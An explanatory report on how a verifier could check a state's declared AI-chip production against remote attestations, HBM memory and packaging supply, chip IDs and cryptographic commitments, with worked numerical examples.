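# Checking a Declared Total of AI Chips Against Remote Attestations, Memory Supply and Packaging

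## What is being counted, and why a declared total needs other evidence

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. Developers use them by the thousand in data centres. Only a few factories in the world can make them, and physical objects are easier to track than code, so researchers often focus on chips when they study how states could verify an agreement to limit what they do with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tracking chips from the factory onwards is also more reliable than searching for secret data centres, which a state can hide among ordinary ones.

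Several proposals would add governance features to AI chips that let a chip prove its identity, report its approximate location, or stop working unless a regulator renews its licence. Suppose two rival states agree to build such features into every AI chip they make, and to tell each other how many they make. One of them, the declaring state, announces a total but refuses to have foreign inspectors permanently in its fabs, the plants where chip production begins. The other side, the verifier, may be a single rival, a group of states or an international body. It must decide whether to believe the total without having anyone inside the fabs. No such agreement exists, and how one would work has only been proposed or calculated.

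Why does the total matter so much? Because many of the other checks start from a list of chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for the number of chips an inspector must pick at random to have a probability *p* of finding at least one of *M* offending chips among *N*:

log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

If a state lists a million chips and puts 10,000 of them to forbidden use, an inspector who checks 230 listed chips at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. This requires checking few chips, but it covers only those on the list. If the state never listed the 10,000, the inspector could check all million listed chips without finding any of them.

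Baker also describes the kind of cheating at issue here, in which a state accurately reports all its chip-making machines but under-reports what they produce. Satellite pictures of the fab are not much help, because the verifier already knows about the fab and the machines in it.

### From wafer to data centre

A chip begins on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which the fab builds many copies of the same circuit. Technicians test the copies electrically and cut the wafer into pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work, which the fab's owner knows and an outsider has to estimate. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *AI chip supply chain constraints* that the logic dies, the ones that compute, are made roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships.

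A logic die needs a lot of data quickly, so the next plant places it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are memory dies joined vertically. Logic and memory usually sit on a silicon interposer, whose fine wiring connects them, and the whole assembly is called an advanced package. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes the version that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sells as CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. From here on, "AI chip" means the finished package, which counts as one chip however many logic dies it holds. A verifier who counted logic dies instead would get twice the right number for a design with two in each package.

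After a final test, an assembler mounts the chip on a board, the board goes into a server, and the server goes to a data centre. Once an operator there switches the chip on, it can send messages to the outside world.

| Stage | What there is to count | Who can count it with no inspector in the fab |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | Wafers started and finished | The fab's owner; outsiders can estimate from the machines and materials it buys |
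| Die test | Working and failed logic dies | The fab's owner |
| Packaging | HBM stacks and interposers used, packages finished | The packaging firm; outside suppliers know what they sold to it |
| Board and server assembly | Boards and servers shipped | Assemblers and their customers, from sales records |
| Data centre | Distinct chip identities that report | The verifier |

Outsiders can see very little of what the first two rows cover, and even a good estimate of wafer output would be weak evidence of how many AI chips were made. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, four leading designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment were among the other uses. A fab with a similar mix could move a few per cent of its wafers to undeclared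 AI chips without changing its wafer total. HBM and advanced packaging, by contrast, go almost exclusively into AI products, so a plant that has used a million HBM stacks has very probably made AI chips with them.

The last row of the table depends on attestations, which are signed messages that prove a chip's identity to a distant party. During manufacture, the maker fixes a private key in the chip, a secret number that should never leave the silicon. The chip signs messages with this key, and the verifier uses the matching public key to check that only the holder of the private key could have produced the signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) pairs such a key with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, so that the message can cover the state of the firmware as well as the chip's identity. Anyone can copy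 an ordinary serial number, and Scher and Thiergart note that it offers no robust protection against an adversary. The attested count is the number of distinct identities that have reported.

### Two bounds on one number

A chip that reports must exist. The attested count is therefore a lower bound on production: the state made at least that many. A chip that needs HBM and advanced packaging cannot exist without them. The number of chips that the available memory and packaging could have produced, the input count, is therefore an upper bound. With *A* for the attested count, *P* for true production and *U* for the input count:

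*A* ≤ *P* ≤ *U*

The declared total, *D*, should fall in the same interval. If *D* is below *A*, the state made more chips than it declared, and the verifier has the signatures as evidence. If *D* is above *U*, either the state has inflated its figure or the verifier has missed some of the supply.

Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 chips for the year, each with eight HBM stacks. The verifier has received attestations from 900,000 distinct identities and believes the state had 8.8 million stacks to use, enough for 1,100,000 chips. The declaration passes, but the same figures leave room for 100,000 undeclared chips.

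Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of 100,000, though they think this would be difficult. If each chip in the example matches one H100, a gap of a tenth of one year's output would be enough to fill a site of that size. A declaration that falls between the bounds may therefore still be false, and the test is weaker when the gap is wider.

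The two bounds also detect different false declarations. A state with secret chips will not let them report, so the attested count will not exceed the declaration and only the input count can reveal them. In the example, the verifier would ask what happened to the 800,000 memory stacks that the declared chips did not need. The state could respond by raising its declaration to 1,100,000 and claiming that the 100,000 secret chips are ordinary governed ones. The declaration would then account for the memory, but those chips still would not report, so the number of declared chips missing from the attested count would double from 100,000 to 200,000. Some chips fail to report for innocent reasons, because they are in storage, in transit or broken, and the verifier would have to ask whether this could plausibly explain all 200,000.

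### What each bound rests on

The lower bound holds only if each identity belongs to one real chip. Somebody could extract a chip's private key and use it elsewhere, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation. This is a serious problem for locating chips, but it does not inflate the count, because a copied key is still one identity. The declaring state could inflate the count, however, because it runs the plant that installs the keys. It could register extra keys that belong to no chip and have an ordinary computer answer for them. A hundred thousand such keys would make the example's declaration of 1,100,000 chips look much more credible than it is.

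A genuine identity also doesn't prove that a chip's other governance features work. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of attacking a chip between design and manufacture and finds no single countermeasure that protects well enough. Chips that the state imported, or made before the accounting began, also send attestations but aren't part of the declared total, so the verifier has to exclude them before comparing the counts.

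The upper bound holds only if the verifier knows the whole supply. This looks manageable for most of the world's AI chips, because Koopmanschap and Barten count only three makers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and one dominant provider of advanced packaging, TSMC. But a state that makes its own AI chips has good reason to make its own memory and packages too. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose using customs data to follow key components across borders, and they name local manufacture as a way to evade the method. If a state makes its own memory, the verifier has to estimate that output too, and it faces the same problem as with chips because it cannot enter the memory plants either.

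Stockpiles and chip design also matter. Stacks that the state bought two years ago can go into this year's chips. If each chip carries four stacks instead of eight, the same 8.8 million stacks are enough for 2,200,000 chips, and a memory count misses any chip that uses no HBM. The result also depends on the assumed packaging yield. For a strict upper bound, the verifier must assume that packaging ruined nothing, which is never true. If the verifier instead assumes that it ruined a tenth of the packages, the input count in the example falls from 1,100,000 to 990,000. This is below the declared total, so a declaration that had passed comfortably would now appear to contradict the evidence.

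### Earlier proposals

Reconciliation means taking counts from different places and explaining the difference between them. The literature since 2023 has come close to this idea without fully proposing it. Most of it proposes monitoring, in which somebody watches production, or follows the chips afterwards, and counts at the source.

Shavit wanted inspectors to draw random samples of chips by serial number, and recognised that this required a complete directory of who owns which chip. To get the total, he would have monitored the production lines. He thought this fairly straightforward because fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer in 2023. Wafers and dies would then travel under guard to the packaging plants, and whoever last held a missing batch would be held responsible for it. Every step relies on monitoring, including at least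 a camera inside the fab.

Baker proposed three checks for under-reporting at declared fabs: putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, continuously monitoring the gates, and watching the fab's purchases for undeclared materials. The first two need equipment or people on site. The third could be a starting point for an input count, but it aims to catch suspicious purchases, not to work out how many chips the purchases allow.

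Scher and Thiergart collected the monitoring options for registering chip production: a registry of plants, a documented chain of custody, tracking of materials and components, and fab inspections with inventory audits. They rated component tracking as moderately feasible and doubted whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. That doubt seems right for raw materials but applies much less to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that manufacturers report their volumes to an international registry, with regular and surprise audits to check the reports, which would also require inspectors to enter the facilities.

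Baker and colleagues describe a lighter chain of custody, in which a verifier would check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Their work does include a true reconciliation, but of chip use. Sensors estimate how much computing a data centre did, and the verifier checks whether the declared jobs account for it.

To help check chip numbers, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that several years of sales records be collected from chipmakers and distributors, so that domestic authorities can compare declared computing clusters with them. Rival states may not be able to trust each other's records, because governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify them, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) caution in *International Security Applications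 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The declaring state is less able to influence a foreign memory maker's sales figures.

Koopmanschap and Barten mostly propose monitoring, in which authorities would track every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a controlled facility, and halt production at any fab they cannot track. They also subtract one count from another to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving something like a million, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. However, none of these works compares a state's declared production with both the chips that report and the inputs that production used up. The subtraction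 takes the 20.2 million as given, but the production figure is what is in dispute for a verifier outside the fab.

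## Writing a declaration that can be checked

The shortest possible declaration is a single number, such as 1,000,000 AI chips this year. A verifier who receives only that number cannot tell which products the state included, whether it counted dies or packages, or how many of the chips were made from parts it already had in January. Later counts could then differ from the declaration for innocent reasons, and a state that was cheating could always use those reasons as an excuse.

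*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their capital ships with tonnage and agreed to notify each other when they replaced one. The paper's draft agreement would require each state to register the AI chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents by location, type, quantity and any unique identifiers, and to update the register at least every 90 days. That register covers installed chips, while a production declaration needs some of the same entries and several others.

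### The entries

A declaration first has to define which chips it covers. The draft agreement leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, and according to its notes, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. It avoids this problem by measuring the capacity of whole clusters, but that doesn't help classify chips as they leave the factory. A limit on the speed of each chip would encourage companies to design chips just below it, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20 when the US restricted exports to China. For a cross-check against memory, the simplest rule is to declare every package that contains HBM, whatever its speed, and to give the number of logic dies and HBM stacks in each type of package.

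The parties also need to agree on when a finished package enters the account, for instance the day it passes its final test. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies leave the fab roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships. If so, nearly every chip in a 90-day account contains dies from an earlier period. The state must therefore also declare its opening stock of finished chips, dies and memory. Huawei's stockpiles already complicate outside estimates of its output.

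The account below uses invented numbers and extends the earlier example of 1,000,000 declared chips and 8.8 million HBM stacks. Each chip has eight stacks and two logic dies.

| | Finished chips | Working logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Made or bought during the year | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 7,800,000 |
| Built into finished chips | – | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
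| Lost in failed packages | – | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Exported | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivered to data centres at home | 930,000 | – | – |
| Closing stock | 90,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

Each column must balance, and the columns must agree with each other. At two dies and eight stacks per package, the losses in both columns correspond to 50,000 failed packages. The state claims that 400,000 of the 800,000 stacks not used in the declared chips went into failed packages and that the rest are in storage. The verifier can ask to see the failed packages and the stored stacks.

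The state reveals its packaging yield, about 95%, but not its wafer yield, because the account starts with working dies. For exports, it should name the recipient and identify the chips, since those chips will send attestations from another country or not at all. The draft agreement would require at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international.

### The number in the silicon

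A state can list its chips one by one only if each has an identifying number. All modern processors have one, according to Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. The usual kind is the electronic chip ID (ECID), which typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. Texas Instruments' *TMS570LC4357-SEP* (2022), a microcontroller data sheet, gives the layout: 24 bits for the lot, 8 for the wafer, 12 for each of the two coordinates and 8 reserved. The company programs the number when it first tests the device, according to its *Die-ID Registers*. Electronic Products & Technology (2017) reported that a 2013 standard, IEEE 1149.1, set the ECID's general format and the languages for programming and reading it.

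The tester writes the number by blowing microscopic fuses while the die is still at the fab. An inspector can later read the number through four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. Software can sometimes read it too. openUBMC's *Get Chip DIEID Info* documents a command that fetches the die ID of chips from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company.

Changing the number is much harder than reading it, because nobody can restore a blown fuse. If 0 stands for an intact fuse, a thief can turn 0101 into 0111 but not into 0011. To write a number of his choice, he would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam, and Cankaya expects that a laboratory could find the traces. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019), however, calls ECID-based protection susceptible to tampering. The disagreement matters for smuggled chips, but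 less for a declaring state, whose own fab blows the fuses. The fab chooses the numbers, so it has no need to alter them, and it could give two chips the same one.

*Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) describes another kind of identity, the physically unclonable function, which is a fingerprint created by random variation in manufacturing. A fab could not easily give two chips the same fingerprint, but it could still leave a chip off its list.

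A useful declaration would list each chip's ECID with its public key. Otherwise the verifier could not tell whether the chip that signed a message is the one on the list. Anyone who has read a chip's ECID can repeat it, but that does not let them sign attestations with the chip's private key. GitCode's *Interface List*, the documentation for Huawei's Atlas 350 accelerator card, has one function for the die ID and separate ones for attestation evidence and a certificate.

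### A total, a list or a commitment

If a state declares just a total, the verifier can test only whether the number falls between the two bounds. An intelligence officer who finds an AI chip in a warehouse cannot tell whether the state counted it. But the total also reveals nothing about the state's customers or yield, which is an advantage for the state.

A full list of identities lets the verifier check far more. It can count the entries, search for duplicates and look up any chip it comes across, and a single chip that should be on the list but isn't proves the declaration false. But the list also reveals sensitive information. If a wafer has room for 60 dies and 36 of them appear on the list, the yield is about 60%, and the lot numbers let a rival track the yield through the year. Once the chips report from data centres, the verifier also learns which customer received which lot. Companies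 guard this sort of information even from their partners. SEMI, the industry association that writes many of the chip industry's standards, presents its traceability standards as a solution to an earlier unwillingness to share device information.

The third form is a cryptographic commitment, a short number that fixes the contents of a list without revealing them. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explores the idea for nuclear warheads, because most states are reluctant to declare their inventories. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies it to North Korea, which could declare all its nuclear sites at the start and reveal them one at a time.

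### A commitment to four chips

The method needs a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short number. With a good one, nobody can work back from the number to the message or find two messages with the same number. A Merkle tree hashes each entry in a list, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one number, called the root, remains.

This example shows the steps with four chips and a toy hash function. Let H(*a*, *b*) be the remainder when 31*a* + 17*b* is divided by 1009. The state gives each chip a secret random number and hashes the number together with the chip's identity.

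| Chip | Identity | Random number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 58 | 81 |
| B | 102 | 413 | 93 |
| C | 103 | 277 | 839 |
| D | 104 | 650 | 148 |

It then combines the hashes: H(81, 93) = 56 for the first pair, H(839, 148) = 273 for the second, and H(56, 273) = 323 for the root. The state publishes 323 and keeps everything else secret.

Suppose an inspector finds chip C. To prove that C is on the list, the state reveals C's random number and two hashes, 148 and 56. The inspector computes H(103, 277) = 839, then H(839, 148) = 273, then H(56, 273) = 323. The final result matches the published root, and the inspector has learned no other chip's identity. For a list of a million chips, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 256 bits each.

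Suppose the state tries to delete C by replacing its identity with 0. The third hash becomes 673, the second pair gives 172, and the root becomes 624. The published root is still 323, so if the verifier asks for the third entry, the state can reveal chip C or refuse, but it cannot show a blank that matches the published root.

A cheat could find two messages with the same hash by hand for this toy function. For a real 256-bit hash, Philippe and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take about 2<sup>128</sup> evaluations, which is infeasible. Rival states could also each propose a function they trust and combine them, so that the commitment holds if either function is sound.

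The random numbers stop a rival from finding the listed ECIDs by brute force. With 60 positions on a wafer, 25 wafers in a lot and 24 bits for the lot number, there are only about 25 billion possible ECIDs. If the state had hashed the ECIDs alone, a rival with a good graphics card could hash every possible ECID within a minute and recover the secret list.

The root also doesn't show how long the list is. A state could declare 1,000,000 chips, commit to a list of 1,100,000, and prove that a secret chip was on the list whenever somebody found one. To prevent this, the parties can number the places in the tree and reject a proof for any place numbered above the declared total.

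A commitment reveals nothing about yield or customers until the state opens an entry, and then only about that chip. Unlike a full list, though, it doesn't let the verifier search for duplicates or look up a chip in private. To check a chip it has found, the verifier must tell the state which one, which may expose the source who found it.

### When the fab keeps its own records

Cankaya wants the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to start doing this now. TSMC very probably has a record of all its chip IDs. It would put them into a Merkle tree and publish a new root with each batch, without revealing the batch's size. Inspectors with clearance could see the IDs later if necessary. The proposal is partly meant to protect against insiders. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people for allegedly stealing TSMC's process secrets, and an employee with enough access could also erase the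 records of smuggled chips. Cankaya adds that a root published today will be more credible than one published during a dispute, and that neither the US nor China would have to trust the other's records.

The original list of chips could itself be fraudulent. Cankaya calls this threat contrived in a footnote, because somebody would have had to make unregistered chips before governments really wanted them, and pressure TSMC without outsiders or whistleblowers noticing. That is a fair reason to set the possibility aside for TSMC's past output, but it is the main worry for a fab in the declaring state. The government that signs the agreement can give the fab orders and knows that the list will matter. It can have the fab leave 100,000 chips off the list before publishing the first root, and every proof would still verify.

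A commitment forces the state to choose its hidden chips in advance. It cannot add a chip to an old list once that chip turns up with a reseller or a defector. A whistleblower who sends only an ECID proves little, because anyone could have invented the number, but a message signed with a key that the maker had certified would be hard to explain away. Philippe and colleagues also rely on discovery to test completeness. Under their proposal, if the US suspected an undeclared site, North Korea would have to prove whether the site was in its commitment, and if it was not, a special inspection would follow. The state would also sign each period's commitment together with a hash of the last one, which ties each commitment to all the earlier ones.

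Early commitments would help with the opening stock, even if they came from a domestic fab. A state that publishes roots years before it negotiates has less reason to falsify them and is less able to predict which falsehood would help it later.

### From dies to packages

The ECID identifies a die, but the declaration counts packages, so someone has to record which dies went into each package. Packaging firms already do this for customers who want to trace failures. UTAC's *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Semiconductors* (2023) describes one firm's process. The firm engraves an identifier on each substrate, the base that will carry the dies. When a machine moves a die from the wafer to the substrate, it records the die's position on each, and later machines add data under the same identifier. A two-dimensional barcode on the finished package can then be used to trace it back to the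 wafer.

UTAC writes about car chips, but the industry has standards for the same records beyond car chips. SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* provides for one device ID from manufacture to the final system. 3D InCites reports work to extend a standard for maps of wafers, frames and trays to meet the tighter quality requirements of advanced packaging.

To link the levels, a verifier could adapt the scheme in *ICtoken* (2024), which identifies a circuit board by the set of chips on it and a whole device by a Merkle hash of its boards' identities. The identity of an AI chip would then be a hash of the ECIDs of its two logic dies and, if the memory maker numbers its stacks, the serial numbers of its eight memory stacks. A package with two dies would have one identity, so it would count as one chip. The scheme would also let a foreign memory maker help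 check the declaration. The maker could pick a hundred serial numbers at random from its sales records, and the verifier could ask the declaring state which packages contain those stacks.

The declaring state can order its plants to falsify these records. It would have to keep the fab's records, the packaging plant's records and the test results consistent for every hidden chip, which is more work than changing a total but well within a government's ability. Records from outside the plants are therefore better evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that inspectors compare manufacturers' reports with the fab's own logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchases by large cloud companies.

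Companies may still resist. When the US standards agency NIST was drafting a traceability framework, the US chip industry association SIA (2025) urged it to avoid even well-meaning efforts that could add requirements and costs. A treaty that mainly required records the plants already keep would be easier to defend.

### Proof of scrap

A state that wants to hide working chips can call them failures. The draft agreement deals with this for installed chips by counting broken ones as functional until somebody certifies that they were destroyed under oversight. The same rule could apply to chips rejected in production, and it would not require an inspector in the fab, because the state can move its rejects to storage elsewhere.

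In the account above, the state would have to produce 50,000 failed packages. If 1,000 of them were missing, a verifier who asked for 114 at random would have a 90% chance of picking at least one missing package. Identifying the packages is difficult because a dead chip may not return its ECID and anyone can copy a printed barcode. An X-ray could at least show whether a package still holds two logic dies and eight memory stacks. This matters because a plant might recover working memory from a failed package, which the draft agreement bans unless the treaty body authorises it.

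Dies that fail on the wafer are harder to deal with. Suppose again that each wafer holds 60 dies and that the state claims a yield of 60%. Its 2,000,000 working dies then came from about 55,600 wafers, which also produced about 1,333,000 failed dies. If the true yield was 66%, the state has another 200,000 working dies, enough for 100,000 secret chips. An outsider could not detect a difference in yield of six percentage points by studying satellite pictures or purchases of silicon.

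The rejected dies could show whether the state had declared good dies as failures and used them in secret chips. After cutting, packaging machines normally pick the good dies off an adhesive film and leave the failures behind, so the holes in the film show how many dies were removed. If 200,000 supposed failures were really in secret chips, 15% of the claimed rejects would be missing, and a verifier who asked to see 15 at random would have a better than 90% chance of picking at least one missing die. The verifier would still have to examine some under a microscope, in case the state had filled the holes with dummies.

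A state that kept its failed dies for inspection would reveal its exact yield and give a rival physical copies of its most advanced design. It could instead crush the dies in front of observers after a count, which protects the design but prevents any later inspection. If the state refuses both, the verifier has no direct evidence about failed dies. It could then detect working dies falsely reported as failures only through the memory and packaging needed to make them into chips.

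## Counting deployed chips by remote attestation

A chip is useful only once it is switched on, and a verifier in another country can then confirm its identity remotely. Companies already rely on this kind of check. A bank that rents GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) from a cloud provider can check that each one is genuine before sending it any data. Nvidia offers this as part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect data while a chip works on it. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. A treaty verifier would use the same check to count chips.

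### One report, step by step

Nvidia publishes only parts of its design for GPU confidential computing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the rest for the H100, a Hopper chip, from patents, scattered documents and experiments with the chip's driver software.

The verifier starts by sending a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The signed reply must include the nonce, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which documents the result of an attestation, lists fields for the nonce, the hardware model and a Universal Entity ID, which identifies the individual device.

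The chip then signs its report. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different device identity key into each chip's fuses, where only a security processor on the chip can read it. The chip derives a second pair of keys, the attestation keys, from measurements it takes as it starts up, and signs the report with the private attestation key rather than the identity key.

To find out whose key made the signature, the verifier needs certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five. The device identity key signs the attestation certificate, and Nvidia's provisioning authority signs the device identity certificate. Above these are the provisioner, model and root certificates. The chip supplies the first two certificates and the driver the other three. A hostile operator could tamper with the driver, so the verifier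 replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It also checks an online Nvidia service for revoked certificates in the chain.

The report also contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. The verifier gets signed reference values from Nvidia and compares them with the records. If they don't match, the chip is not in the expected state.

This last comparison matters less for counting production. Nvidia warns that a genuine Hopper chip can fail it after a repair that permanently disables a faulty memory channel, because older drivers don't recognise the change. Excluding such chips would make the tally too low. A chip with the wrong firmware may break other rules of the agreement, but it still belongs in the production count. For the same reason, the tally should use the device identity and not the attestation key, which could change with the chip's configuration.

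To count a chip under the treaty, the verifier must also find it on the declared list. If the declaration pairs each public key with an electronic chip ID, the verifier can look up the key. If the state has published only a commitment to the list, each report must come with a proof that the key is on it. The state could hash the chip ID separately within each entry, so that the proof reveals the key but not the chip's position on its wafer. Because each die in a package may have its own key, the list must also show which keys belong to the same package.

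In the running example, the state declared 1,000,000 chips and the verifier received reports from 900,000. With weekly reports, the year's tally might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Signed messages received | 47,000,000 |
| Messages that failed the nonce, signature or certificate check | 100,000 |
| Distinct device identities in the other messages | 1,370,000 |
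| Of these, on lists from earlier years | 430,000 |
| Imported chips | 40,000 |
| On this year's list | 900,000 |
| On no list | 0 |

The imported chips are easy to separate because their certificates lead to a different root. A chip that reported in March and broke in June stays in the count because the state made it. The last row is the most dangerous for a cheating state, because even one identity that has a valid certificate from the state's own chipmaker but is on no list would show that the declaration was incomplete.

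### What is public about Chinese chips

In a white paper on its security technology, Huawei (2025) describes similar features on its Ascend AI chips. The chips have a hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that the other security features rely on, and they use DICE, a standard way of deriving keys from a hardware secret and the software that the chip loads. They also support remote attestation, with a report containing the chip's identity and security status.

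The basic parts of a count therefore seem to exist, but the white paper's account of Ascend doesn't specify who issues the identity keys, when the chip receives them or what the certificate chain looks like. Huawei does publish some of this for other products. Its documentation for Kunpeng server processors explains which certificate a customer needs to check a report and comes with an open-source verification library. The published list of attestation functions for the Atlas 350 card, however, doesn't specify who vouches for the certificate.

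*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, presents a design for confidential computing on Huawei's Ascend chips. *GuardAIn* describes a working prototype on the Ascend 910A, but the researchers had to modify the firmware. The prototype therefore doesn't show that the 910As already in data centres can send attestation reports, and a count might have to begin with a later generation. There is even less public information about the identity keys of other Chinese AI chips, such as Cambricon's.

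### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that someone with the private key answered after the verifier sent the challenge. To count one chip for each key, the verifier must also know that nobody issued keys without chips and that no two chips share a key. A bank can reasonably trust Nvidia on both points, because Nvidia would gain little by deceiving it. A declaring state could gain a lot by deceiving the verifier, and its own firm signs the certificates, so every certificate in the chain can be valid for a key that has never been inside a chip.

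In the running example, if ordinary servers answered for 100,000 invented keys, the attested count would rise to 1,000,000. Even if the state had raised its declaration to 1,100,000 to cover its secret chips, the attested count would fall only 100,000 short of it, no more than before.

The state could also burn one key into two chips, which would then count as one. If chips stop working without a licence tied to their identity, this would let a secret chip run on a declared chip's licence. Otherwise copying the key seems pointless, because a secret chip that never reports doesn't need one.

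Attestation also has known weaknesses. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia didn't design confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A declaring state has that access to all of its chips.

### When the state's own firm issues the keys

Both sides could jointly certify each chip. Existing hardware can hold certificates from more than one authority. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the ConnectX-9 network card keeps the maker's certificate chain in one slot and lets customers add their own chains in others. A treaty verifier could put its own certificate in a second slot on each chip and count only the chips that have that certificate. It would issue no more certificates than the number of chips the state had declared.

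That limits the number of identities but doesn't prove that they belong to chips. If the state only sends a list of public keys for signature, it can include invented ones, so someone from the verifier's side has to see each chip. Nvidia runs a certifying authority at each facility that manufactures its switch trays. A treaty could set one up at the packaging plant or a nearby depot, rather than in the fab, to certify chips after the final test. A million chips a year is about 2,740 a day. If each took a minute, two test stations working around the clock would be enough. The state might accept foreign staff at a depot more readily than in its fabs, though it might also consider its packaging plants too sensitive.

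Spot checks need far fewer people. The verifier picks reporting identities at random and asks to see the chips. An inspector connects to the board, sends a fresh nonce and watches the chip respond. If 100,000 of 1,000,000 reporting identities were invented, 22 draws would give a 90% chance of picking at least one. If only 1,000 were invented, the same chance would require about 2,300 draws, but such a small fraud would hardly affect the count.

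The state must get little notice of an inspection, or it could prepare a spare chip to answer with the invented key. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises a proposed US law because it calls for "periodic" inspections, which wouldn't have to be random or come at short notice. Spot checks are also weak against shared keys, because the declared chip will answer the inspector correctly and the state only has to keep the undeclared chip with the same key from responding.

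A third approach is to set tasks that only real hardware can do quickly enough. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that measures how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern of these times hardly changed during six hours at full load, with a median variation of 0.09 clock cycles. The pattern can also be used to identify the type of chip. On Nvidia's B200, which has two dies, processing units took 30 cycles longer to reach memory on the other die's side. The program correctly told two physical chips apart every time, but they were different products, which are easier to distinguish than two chips of the same model.

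An ordinary server that answered for an invented key would have to fake this pattern. A state that controls the server could try recording a real chip's result and sending it again. Tee and Happel's test makes this harder. Parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and tiny manufacturing differences affect which part gets there first. The verifier sends a new seed each time, which changes the race, so an old answer is useless. They tried this on 24 Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and using the better match of two runs identified it every time. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and temperature changes, or that nobody can simulate a chip fast enough to pass.

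The test also requires someone to record each chip's fingerprints before sale, and the verifier can use each seed only once. A challenge every week for about two years would require 100 seeds. Recording eight runs per seed, at 2.9 seconds each, would take 39 minutes per chip. For a million chips a year, about 74 would be under test at any moment, which a depot could easily manage.

If the state does the recording alone, the verifier could still give every chip the same seed and look for matching fingerprints, which would suggest that one chip was answering for several identities. This is much harder with a million chips, which form about 500 billion pairs, than with 24, which form 276. Even if one in a million pairs of different chips matched by accident, the verifier would have about 500,000 false alarms to investigate.

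The verifier could partly avoid this problem by sending a heavy workload to all the identities at once. To answer for 100,000 invented keys, the state would need 100,000 more real chips. In the example it could use its secret chips, but it would have to interrupt their work and connect them. The verifier would then be right that a million chips exist, but wrong about which ones. Such a test would also stop everybody else's work, so the parties probably couldn't run it often.

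Of these methods, spot checks look the most practical to start with. They work with today's hardware and can catch a large number of invented keys in a few visits. Joint certification is stronger because it covers every chip, and it can check for shared keys at the same time. However, it needs people at a depot all year. Fingerprints could make both methods more reliable if they work at scale.

### How often, and from where

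Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. One report per chip is enough for a production count, because the chip then stays in the tally. Later reports can show that the chip is still in use and has not moved.

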